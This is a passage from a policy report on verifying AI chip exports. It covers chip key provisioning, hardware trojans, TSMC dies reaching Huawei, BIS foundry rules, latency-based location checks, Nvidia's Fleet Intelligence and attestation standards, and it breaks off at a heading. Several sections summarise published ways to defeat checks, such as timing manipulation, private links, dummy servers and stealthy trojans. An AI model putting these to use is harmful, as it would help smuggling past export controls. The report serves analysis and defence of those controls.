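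Ansari also mentions physical unclonable functions, circuits whose output depends on tiny random differences in manufacturing. A chip with one can regenerate its secret each time it starts, so it doesn't have to store a copy that someone could steal. Ansari's source calls for more research on their security and feasibility before anyone relies on them to identify AI chips.

| Where the secret comes from | Who could learn or guess it | Who could register a false chip |
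|---|---|---|
| The chip's own random-number circuit | A designer or foundry that weakened the circuit | The test firm, or the designer's certificate office |
| A security module outside the chip | Whoever runs the module or handles the keys on the way | The same people |
| Manufacturing variation in the chip | Anyone who can model the circuit or read its output at the factory | The test firm, or the designer's certificate office |

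The designer's certificate office appears in every row, directly or as the likely operator of the module, because it can certify any key. Either of the first two methods could have produced the H100's fused keys. BIS might not mind which one Nvidia uses, since it can question an American company under American law, but a Chinese verifier would need to know and would probably want its own observers on the test line.

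Whichever method the designer chooses, someone has to keep a record linking each chip's serial number to its certificate. A useful record would also list the die's wafer, its position on that wafer, its package, its test results and its first buyer. Without these details, a certificate proves that Nvidia registered a key but not which piece of silicon holds it.

### Why it is hard to show that silicon matches the design

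A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a chip's circuits that does something the designer did not intend. In a chip-level control, it might leak the secret key or make a counter skip operations. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one that waits for a trigger. If the trigger were a particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to go through them all.

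Researchers have shown how small such a change can be. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) altered the design of a random-number generator that Intel used in its processors. They changed only the impurities that set the electrical behaviour of some transistors, and added no transistors or wires. The weakened generator could still pass its built-in self-test and standard tests of randomness. Weakening the generator in this way is the attack on provisioning described above. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a chip with a trojan about as small as a single logic gate. The trojan slowly gathered charge while a program repeated an unusual sequence of instructions, then gave that program control of the processor.

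The most direct check is the kind of teardown Petrie proposed, in which inspectors photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design file. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made small changes to the design files of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the silicon, and a second team looked for the differences. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all in the most advanced chip, made on a 28-nanometre process. It also raised about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers build a chip.

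These results are encouraging, but the H100 would be much harder to inspect. TSMC makes it on a process several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Even at a generous 50 transistors per cell, its 80 billion transistors make up 1.6 billion cells. At the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would have more than 500,000 false alarms to investigate. They could reduce the work by examining only the root of trust and the circuits connected to it, but they would then miss a trojan elsewhere that could reach the root of trust.

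Some differences between a chip and the customer's original file are also innocent, because foundries add dummy structures that are not in that file. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), submitted to BIS, explains that dummy transistors do no computing and keep etching and polishing even across the chip. An inspector would need the foundry's final file to tell dummy transistors from unauthorized additions, and would therefore rely on the foundry for evidence of its own wrongdoing.

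Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so inspectors can only check a sample. If someone altered a mask, every chip has the trojan, and one careful examination could find it. If only 1% of chips have it, inspectors must take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of including a bad one, and must then recognise the trojan.

No foundry is publicly known to have put a trojan into a customer's commercial chip. TSMC would risk its whole business by doing so. The danger matters most to a government that thinks another state could force TSMC to do it. For export control, there is much better evidence of customers lying about who they are.

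### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

US export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Four years later TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die that TSMC had made. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC then informed the US and Taiwanese governments. The die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining supplier Bitmain. According to Reuters' sources, cited by TechSpot, Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC.

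TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Clarke pointed out in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a US restricted list at the time. A routine search for the customer's name would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The orders were for roughly $500 million worth of wafers, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, by Epoch AI's figures, so two million dies would be enough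 for a million accelerators. At about 80 dies to a wafer, TSMC would have processed at least 25,000 wafers. TechInsights found TSMC-made dies in the 910C, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

TSMC had the layout and knew how many wafers it had made, but outsiders made the discovery by taking apart a finished product, when Huawei already had the dies. A control in Nvidia's chips would not have helped either, because Huawei designed this one and had no reason to include a lock controlled by the US government. A requirement on chip designers therefore also depends on foundries rejecting designs that lack the control.

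In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the maximum fine on $500 million of wafers would be about $1 billion. In its August 2026 letter, the House committee still called the penalty "potential", and no settlement appears to have been announced since.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

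The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. It explains how a foundry can fail to recognise a restricted chip. The contract may forbid the foundry to study the design file. Even if the foundry can study it, its engineers may struggle to work out the chip's performance. And if the customer takes the dies to another company for packaging, that company can combine them into something more powerful.

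BIS had earlier advised foundries to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that customers could order a die just under the threshold. The new rule therefore relies on the production process, which the foundry always knows, and the transistor count of the finished package, which manufacturers can also check.

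A foundry or packaging firm that exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The original rule gave it three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on an approved list, or meets the conditions for "authorised" status, and vouches for the chip. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent, Alphabet.
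- A foundry outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo attests that the finished package is below the limit, which starts at 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm on a second approved list, which began with 24 names, attests to the same thing.

Authorised designers are headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and have no parent company in China. They must give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry completes a questionnaire for BIS. Warning signs include a freight company named as the final destination and a customer who seems to be paying too much. Every quarter, the foundry reports which restricted or presumed-restricted chips it sold to each authorised designer, and how many.

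These reports are the nearest thing in US law to an official production count, but they leave out most of the chips that matter because foundries do not have to file them for approved designers, such as Nvidia. The reports therefore give BIS regular figures on less familiar companies but not on the accelerators that smugglers most want.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also found practical faults in the rule. When a foundry needs confirmation from an approved packaging firm, it has to get it before shipping the wafers, so the packaging firm has to vouch for a product it has not yet made. A company that only tests chips can join the approved list, though the Association says only the company doing the packaging can confirm the transistor count. The rule also did not say whether dummy transistors counted towards the 30 billion. The Association wanted exemptions for prototypes and for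 chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which would have greatly reduced its members' paperwork. Its objection about timing is harder to dismiss, because a promise about a planned package is weaker evidence than a transistor count from a finished one.

A more serious problem was legal. The rule set out when to presume that a chip was restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this had reopened the route that Huawei used. In an August letter, the House committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied, and added that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it.

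The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, but keeps the presumption for foundries and packaging firms. It leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer comes from a country for which AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the narrower options apply to designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Licences are again required for several groups of countries, including China, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The changes took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

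*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the main target is Chinese companies that order through shell companies in third countries. It also reports fears that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms will lose business. A shell company could still register in a country outside the licensed groups and hide its Chinese owner. The foundry would then have to discover the ownership itself, which TSMC failed to do when Huawei was behind Sophgo.

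Designers had until April 2026 to apply for approved status or lose their authorised status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. From then on, a company that has applied stays authorised for only 180 days, so BIS will have to decide quickly or interrupt some legitimate orders.

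### Why nobody has the full record

TSMC, the packaging firm, Nvidia and the server maker each hold part of a chip's record. TSMC and the packaging firm usually know only who ordered the chip, not who will run it. A diverted chip could go unnoticed even if all four companies are honest, because no one compares their records.

Subcontracting adds more gaps in oversight. The first list of approved packaging and test firms included KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil. BIS now says both countries present a higher risk of diversion. A firm's listing reflects its record and its ability to prevent diversion, but it does not mean an inspector is present during testing. If a designer sends dies to one country for packaging and another for testing, each firm sees only its own part of the process, so a missing tray could be scrap, a late delivery or theft.

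Companies also have good reasons to keep counts secret. Nvidia's competitors could learn about its costs from the number of good dies per wafer, and about its sales, before it reported them, from the number of finished chips. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and AMD and can't share one customer's figures with the other. Confidential reports to a government would avoid much of this disclosure to competitors, as the quarterly reports for authorised designers already do. But they would not satisfy China, which could see only what Washington chose to share.

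Ansari describes a single registry that would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and rates it as near-term. Six of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include tracking chip production, but only three include factory inspections. One proposal in Ansari's review would put the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are hard to alter, but this could not stop a test firm from entering a false serial number.

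A simpler system could catch many discrepancies. Suppose TSMC reported 100,000 good dies for a single-die accelerator, and the packaging firm reported 97,000 finished chips and 2,500 pieces of scrap. An auditor would know that 500 dies were missing, and could also ask to see the scrap. If Nvidia had issued 97,200 certificates, the auditor would also look for 200 keys that matched no finished chip. BIS could start by extending the quarterly reports to approved designers and asking for serial numbers as well as quantities. It would also need reports from packaging firms, because a foundry's count ends when the dies leave the building.

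## Server makers and data-centre operators: running a location check

Factory records can show that an accelerator exists, but they end when it leaves the factory. Many operators buy from Nvidia or a server maker. Others buy from the many small resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Location verification checks which region a chip is in. It would let the operator at the end of this chain show that the chip reached its declared destination and stayed there.

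GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, and they are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites researchers who faked them with about $200 of equipment. Most proposals for checking a chip's location therefore use landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places, and measure how long the chip takes to answer them. A cheat can delay an answer but can't send it faster than light, so the response time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

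### One check from start to finish

Suppose a Japanese company declares that a chip is in its Tokyo data centre, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The steps below draw on Avellar and Grunewald and on an unsigned technical memo with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The operator lets the landmark's messages through its firewall. A registry lists the chip's identity, owner and Tokyo address. | Operator; keeper of the registry |
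| Challenge | The Osaka landmark sends a fresh random number and starts its clock. | Landmark operator |
| Relay | The server's CPU passes the number to the GPU. | Server maker and data-centre operator |
| Signed reply | The GPU signs the number with its own key, and the CPU sends the result back. | Chip designer, which wrote the firmware |
| Timing | The landmark stops its clock. It repeats the exchange about 20 times and keeps the shortest time. | Landmark operator |
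| Decision | The verifier checks the signature, converts the time into a distance and compares the result with the registry. | Verifier |
| Report | The verifier records a pass, or repeats a doubtful check over hours or days before it alerts BIS. | Verifier, then BIS |

The relay is needed because most accelerators can't run the exchange by themselves, but it also creates an opening for fraud. If the CPU had a copy of the GPU's key, the owner could leave the CPU in Tokyo to answer the landmark's challenges and ship the GPU to Shanghai. The GPU therefore has to sign every challenge itself, and its key must never leave it.

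Nobody has settled who would run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give the job to chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. The memo suggests renting servers from cloud companies and getting help from network-security firms. IAPS leaves open whether the designer or an agency such as BIS should verify locations.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. If a round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km. It had to go out and come back, so the chip can be no more than half that distance from the landmark:

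- maximum distance = 200*t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km.

IAPS tried the method on measured round-trip times between data centres. The round trip between Osaka and Tokyo took 9.33 milliseconds, so a verifier in Osaka could tell that a chip in Tokyo was within 933 km. The nearest part of China is about 960 km from Osaka, so the verifier could rule China out. The round trip between Osaka and Shanghai took 48.48 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. That range includes most of China but also all of Japan. A slow reply therefore doesn't show which country a chip is in, and IAPS would treat it as a reason to investigate.

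The Tokyo chip passed by about a quarter of a millisecond. If the GPU had taken 5 milliseconds to sign the challenge, the landmark would have measured 14.33 milliseconds. That would have raised the distance limit by 500 km to 1,433 km, and an honest operator would have failed to clear its chip because Nvidia's firmware was slow.

The verifier could reliably subtract the 5 milliseconds only if signing always took that long. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an owner could hide extra distance in any variation, or speed up the calculation by overclocking the chip. If an owner cut the signing time to 1 millisecond and the verifier still subtracted 5, the chip could be 400 km farther away than it appeared. Chip-security engineers quoted by Semiconductor Engineering therefore want the chip to sign and return the message as soon as possible,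 so this part of the check's accuracy depends on the chip's designer.

The network also adds delays. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 km, which is too large to rule out any location on Earth.

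Landmark operators can reduce such errors by choosing sites with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers. They can also calibrate the system by timing messages between landmarks, which shows how far a message usually travels in a given time. The memo proposes a curve that covers about 95% of these measurements. The curve gives a tighter distance estimate than the speed of light does, but about one in 20 ordinary readings falls outside it.

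Smugglers could also exploit calibration, because it assumes that messages travel over the ordinary internet. A smuggler could lease a private fibre line, which IAPS prices at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, to avoid the usual congestion and make the chip seem closer than it is. This would not defeat the plain limit of 100*t* km, since light travels no faster in a private fibre. To beat that limit, the smuggler would have to send the signal by radio or laser, at up to 300 km per millisecond. A verifier could allow for this by using 150*t* km instead, but the Tokyo chip's circle would then grow to 1,400 km and include part of China. Based on rough experiments, IAPS guesses that a limit based on the vacuum speed might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time.

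More landmarks would help with most of these problems. If a landmark in Tokyo got its reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 200 km, and a millisecond of error would hardly matter. Taiwan is harder, because much of it is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast. A useful reply there would have to arrive in under 2 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it.

IAPS expects that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald budget $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks alone. The upper figure would pay for more than 1,900 landmark servers at IAPS's highest running cost of $6,500 each. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the chips.

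### Results of published tests

The closest thing to a full trial is a prototype on Nvidia's H100, which Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful H100 demonstration. Other tests cover only parts of the problem.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* timed messages between a rented cloud machine and public servers at known places to test whether the machine could have been at any of 11 decoy data-centre sites around the world. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys, but not the other two. Of the 169 servers that replied, one gave a physically impossible time because its operator had registered the wrong location. The analysis discarded that reading because it disagreed with the rest. An enforcement system would also need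 to discard such readings, since a server with the wrong registered location could let a smuggled chip pass the check.

The memo cites two larger studies of internet geolocation. One was accurate to about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and the other was about as accurate in the United States with 450. IAPS mentions a method with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. That would be enough to identify the country in most places, but the median doesn't show how large the worst errors are, which an investigator would want to know before accusing anyone.

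Researchers have also tested ways to cheat. In one study that IAPS cites, adding delays shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent position by about 700 km. The first attack matters less if the verifier checks only whether a chip is close enough to a landmark, instead of estimating its position, because added delay makes the chip fail that check. The second works against both kinds of check, so a landmark inside China would be risky even though it would improve coverage.

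Tee and Happel looked for a way to identify a chip even if its key had been stolen. Their program makes the processors inside a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs slightly from chip to chip. On 24 H200s, it identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and every time when it used the better of two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by 1%, the 29-millisecond difference would add 2,900 km of uncertainty to the chip's estimated location. The method could help confirm which chip is responding, but it would need to be much faster or have a very consistent run time to help locate the chip.

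### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The first large commercial system began as a maintenance tool. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring fleets of GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings of power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, errors and software settings to an online service that Nvidia hosts, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. The agent can't change how a GPU works, and Nvidia said its GPUs had no kill switches or tracking hardware.

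The software can nevertheless estimate location. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* cites a Reuters report that the software would use the delay between a GPU and Nvidia's own servers, with an accuracy similar to looking up an internet address. Nvidia would therefore operate the landmark servers and verify the location, as well as design the chip.

Nvidia released the finished service, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026 and offers it free. Once a day, or when the customer asks, it uses attestation to check that each Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can use the monitoring but not this integrity check. The May announcement describes the inventory, health alerts and attestation but no timing test. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", but new machines appear as unassigned, and Nvidia's *Fleet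 Intelligence User Guide* tells operators to create the zones themselves. A zone named "Singapore" therefore shows what the operator entered, and an auditor would also need the timing data to check the location.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (specialist AI cloud firms) outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance programme was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia may also be using its commercial influence in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

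The operator and Nvidia can both see the data. BIS would see it in an audit, but Nvidia has not said whether it or the customer would hand over the records, or how much BIS could request. Both points affect how useful an audit would be. An operator that supplied its own report could leave out a machine, but Nvidia could compare the report with the data its service had received.

The requirement does not cover American cloud companies, foreign universities and businesses that run GPUs only for themselves, or chips made by AMD or Google. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The new rule should raise that share, but only by adding companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia openly. Nvidia could not switch off a smuggled GPU that showed up in China, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software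 that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* suggests that the company could probably use the data to work out how it got there.

### When chips are offline, moved or under repair

A chip can't respond to a landmark until it is installed. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing reveals nothing about a chip's location between export and installation, so a smuggler who diverts a shipment in transit never has to fake a check. A registry could set a deadline for each new chip's first response, and the verifier could ask the server maker and the buyer about any chip that missed it.

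Some data centres stay off the internet permanently to protect models or government work. Nvidia's agent has an offline mode that saves readings to a file, but someone could have produced the file anywhere. An inspector could instead seal a landmark inside the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure processors attached to AI chips, notes that a landmark very close to the device could locate it very precisely. The inspector would then have to make sure nobody moved the landmark and the chips together.

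Avellar and Grunewald describe another method that needs no network. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to get them to Kuala Lumpur in time. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald consider the burden on owners small, since data centres replace faulty GPUs anyway. But the newest servers mount several processors on one board, so a request for one GPU could put others out of use too.

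Ordinary repairs also complicate the records. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would remove about 450 a year. Unrecorded removals would look like theft or smuggling, but if the verifier accepted every claim of a fault, a dishonest technician could write off working GPUs and sell them. The server maker could provide a second record when it received the faulty part.

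Technicians also move working GPUs from one server to another. A registry based on the servers' serial numbers would then have two wrong entries, so it should use the identity in each GPU's certificate. Resale takes more coordination, because the seller, the buyer and the registry have to agree on the new owner and address. When a chip moves to another site, its usual response time may change, and IAPS suggests treating a sudden change as a clue that the chip has moved. But the response time may also have changed because the internet provider changed the route.

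False alarms could overwhelm the investigators. If a verifier checked 100,000 chips a day and wrongly failed only 0.1%, it would have 100 false alarms daily. Repeating the checks over several days, as the memo proposes, would remove those caused by temporary congestion, but not those from an operator whose messages always took a long detour. Chips in one building also share a connection, so a broken cable could make thousands of them fail at once. The verifier would do better to group failures by site and call the operator and its internet provider before alerting BIS.

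A failed check may still lead to a visit, and inspectors can be deceived too. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A dummy server can't sign a challenge, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors switch on a sample of the chips and request an attestation.

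### Registries and the chips nobody can trace

A location check works only on chips that someone has agreed to connect, so it can't find the others, and there may be many of them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

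Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about three million frontier AI chips, only 15% of the world's total. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with access to company records should be able to locate more.

A registry would let the verifier identify chips that failed to respond. If an operator in Malaysia had registered 1,000 GPUs and only 900 responded, the verifier would know which 100 to ask about. Without the registry, it would see 900 successful checks and would not know that any were missing. A registry would also make cheating harder, because a smuggler would need chips registered close to their real location.

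BIS already has some of the information. Licence applications and export filings list quantities and buyers, but they show what companies have shipped, and a chip may have moved since. Foreign data centres in a BIS programme for pre-approved buyers must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending these requirements and building a central registry of serial numbers and owners. American exporters could report the first sale, but tracking later sales abroad would require help from foreign companies and governments. New chips could enter the registry as they left the factory. For older ones, BIS would have to rely on owners to register them, perhaps in return for warranty service or permission to buy more.

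### Operators' objections

Honest customers do most of the work of running location checks. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, but he said the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. IAPS argues that checks on individual chips could reduce the need to restrict whole countries. BIS could strengthen that argument by promising faster licences to operators whose chips pass.

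Operators may also worry about confidentiality. Reply times alone reveal little, because they give only a rough position that the operator has usually declared already. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each GPU is, which could show a competitor or a foreign government how much computing a company was doing. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it sends, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the reply times, so BIS could ask for just those.

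*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a more private version. The device would contact a landmark without identifying itself, measure the delay and sign a statement that it was in a permitted area, without giving its exact location. The verifier would depend on the device's own clock, and IAPS warns that keeping accurate time inside a chip creates security problems.

Another fear is that a location check will lead to an off-switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that the Act must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, which leaves Nvidia free to add one. Operators also have some reason to expect pressure for more, since both IAPS and the memo discuss slowing or disabling chips that fail a check. The memo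 says this should wait until thorough tests have shown the system to be accurate and secure. An automatic off-switch could stop an honest operator's data centre because of a wrong reading, whereas a reporting system would lead to some phone calls and perhaps an inspection.

IAPS compares location checks to spam filters, which are worth having even though some spam gets through. By that reasoning, honest operators have reason to run the checks even if a well-funded smuggler can cheat. The comparison holds for careless resellers and for companies that fear losing their supply of chips. It is less convincing for a buyer who already has the GPUs and never connects them to anything that Nvidia or BIS can reach.

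## Standards bodies: agreeing on what a chip must prove and how

Fleet Intelligence covers only Nvidia's chips. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has 600 accelerators from Nvidia and 400 from AMD, and BIS wants evidence that all 1,000 are genuine and run approved firmware. If each designer used its own report format, BIS would need separate software for each and would have to work out whether passing one designer's checks was as strong evidence as passing the other's. Five designers and four organisations that check chips would need 20 translations between their formats, but only nine if everyone converted to and from one common format.

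Standards bodies bring companies together to agree on such formats. Their standards are voluntary, and companies adopt them mainly for commercial reasons, as the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo explain in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025). One company's product can also become the standard because so many people use it, and Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming GPUs. Without an agreed format for governance, Nvidia's own could spread in the same way, and AMD would have to follow a format that its main competitor could change.

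Standards bodies have already settled much of what a verifier needs, mostly to help companies keep hackers out of their servers.

### Identity: DICE

A chip needs an identity that changes if someone alters its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes a way to create one, which engineers call DICE. The Group is an industry body. When the chip starts, DICE takes four steps:

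1. A small piece of trusted code takes a digital fingerprint of the first firmware that will run.
2. It mixes this fingerprint with the chip's own secret, using a function that nobody can feasibly reverse.
3. It erases every trace of the secret from memory and blocks access to it.
4. It passes the result to the firmware, which can use it to make the chip's keys.

In the simplest version, the calculation in the second step is:

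- identifier = H(secret ‖ H(firmware))

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. If malware replaces the firmware, the inner fingerprint changes, so the malware gets a different identifier and can't sign with the old keys. The H100 derives its report-signing key in much the same way.

A legitimate update also changes the identifier, so the designer needs a way to connect the new identity to the old one. The standard leaves that method to the manufacturer. It also allows the manufacturer to know the secret, depending on how the manufacturer provisions the chip.

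A foreign government might worry more about the code that does the calculation, because nothing measures that code. The standard allows two kinds of DICE, one that can never change after manufacture and one that accepts updates through a secure process that its manufacturer controls. Updating the second kind would not normally change the identifier, so a verifier would see no difference. A government that did not trust the manufacturer would want the first kind, though the manufacturer could then never fix a flaw in it.

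### Messages: SPDM

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), maintained by the industry association DMTF, defines the messages one component uses to query another. A server's management controller can use the same messages to check a GPU, a network card and a disk from three different makers. The two components first select a version of SPDM and the cryptography to use. The controller can then request certificates and signed firmware measurements, or set up an encrypted connection. The H100 uses SPDM for attestation.

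Accelerators stay in service for years, so new versions of a standard have to work with old ones. Under the DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a device that supports version 1.2 can communicate with one that supports only 1.0 if both use 1.0. BIS could therefore still query old chips after a revision, but it wouldn't get any information that the revision had added.

DMTF deliberately leaves policy out of SPDM. A chip can use SPDM to report which firmware it runs, but someone else has to decide whether that firmware is acceptable. SPDM messages also have space for "opaque data", whose meaning each company decides. Nvidia could probably put a count of operations there without waiting for a new standard, but BIS would then depend on Nvidia to explain the number.

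### Roles: RFC 9334

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles involved in attestation without prescribing a message format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than an internet standard.

Suppose BIS licenses the Malaysian company's H100s on condition that it proves every quarter that they are genuine and run approved firmware.

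| Role in RFC 9334 | Who fills it | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The H100, in the operator's server | Signed evidence of its identity and firmware |
| Endorser | Nvidia, relying on records from the packaging and test firm | A certificate that the signing key belongs to a genuine H100 |
| Reference-value provider | Nvidia for the GPU; the server maker for its own firmware | Fingerprints of approved firmware |
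| Verifier | Nvidia's attestation service or an independent body | A signed result, after comparing the evidence with the certificate and fingerprints |
| Relying party | BIS | A decision on whether the operator has met the condition |

The operator owns the attester and relays its messages but does not vouch for anything. TSMC has no role in this scheme, although Nvidia's certificate is only as reliable as the factory records behind it. Someone must also write the verifier's rules. If BIS left that to Nvidia, the company would decide how old a chip's firmware could be before the chip failed a US government check.

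Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the operator sends the evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it passes to BIS. In the background-check model, the operator sends the evidence to BIS, which forwards it to the verifier.

Under the passport model, BIS would learn less about the operator's machines, and the operator could show the same result to several governments. But the operator could withhold a bad result, so BIS would have to treat a missing result as a failure. The background-check model avoids that problem and would let BIS send the evidence to a second verifier if it doubted the first. But the operator would have to trust BIS with the evidence, which can reveal that a machine has weak firmware.

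Different chips produce different evidence, but a verifier can translate it into a result in the same format for every maker. BIS could therefore get comparable results for Nvidia and AMD chips without asking either company to redesign anything. This would require a common format for results, which the IETF has not finished. The list *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a 2024 draft on results for organisations that deal with a mix of devices and verifiers. A separate format for certificates and reference values was still a draft in early 2026.

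Even if the chips passed, BIS would not know whether they were the H100s it had licensed. It would have to compare the identities in the results with its own registry. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example of an employer that wants only its own laptops on its network, not just any healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

### An open design: Caliptra

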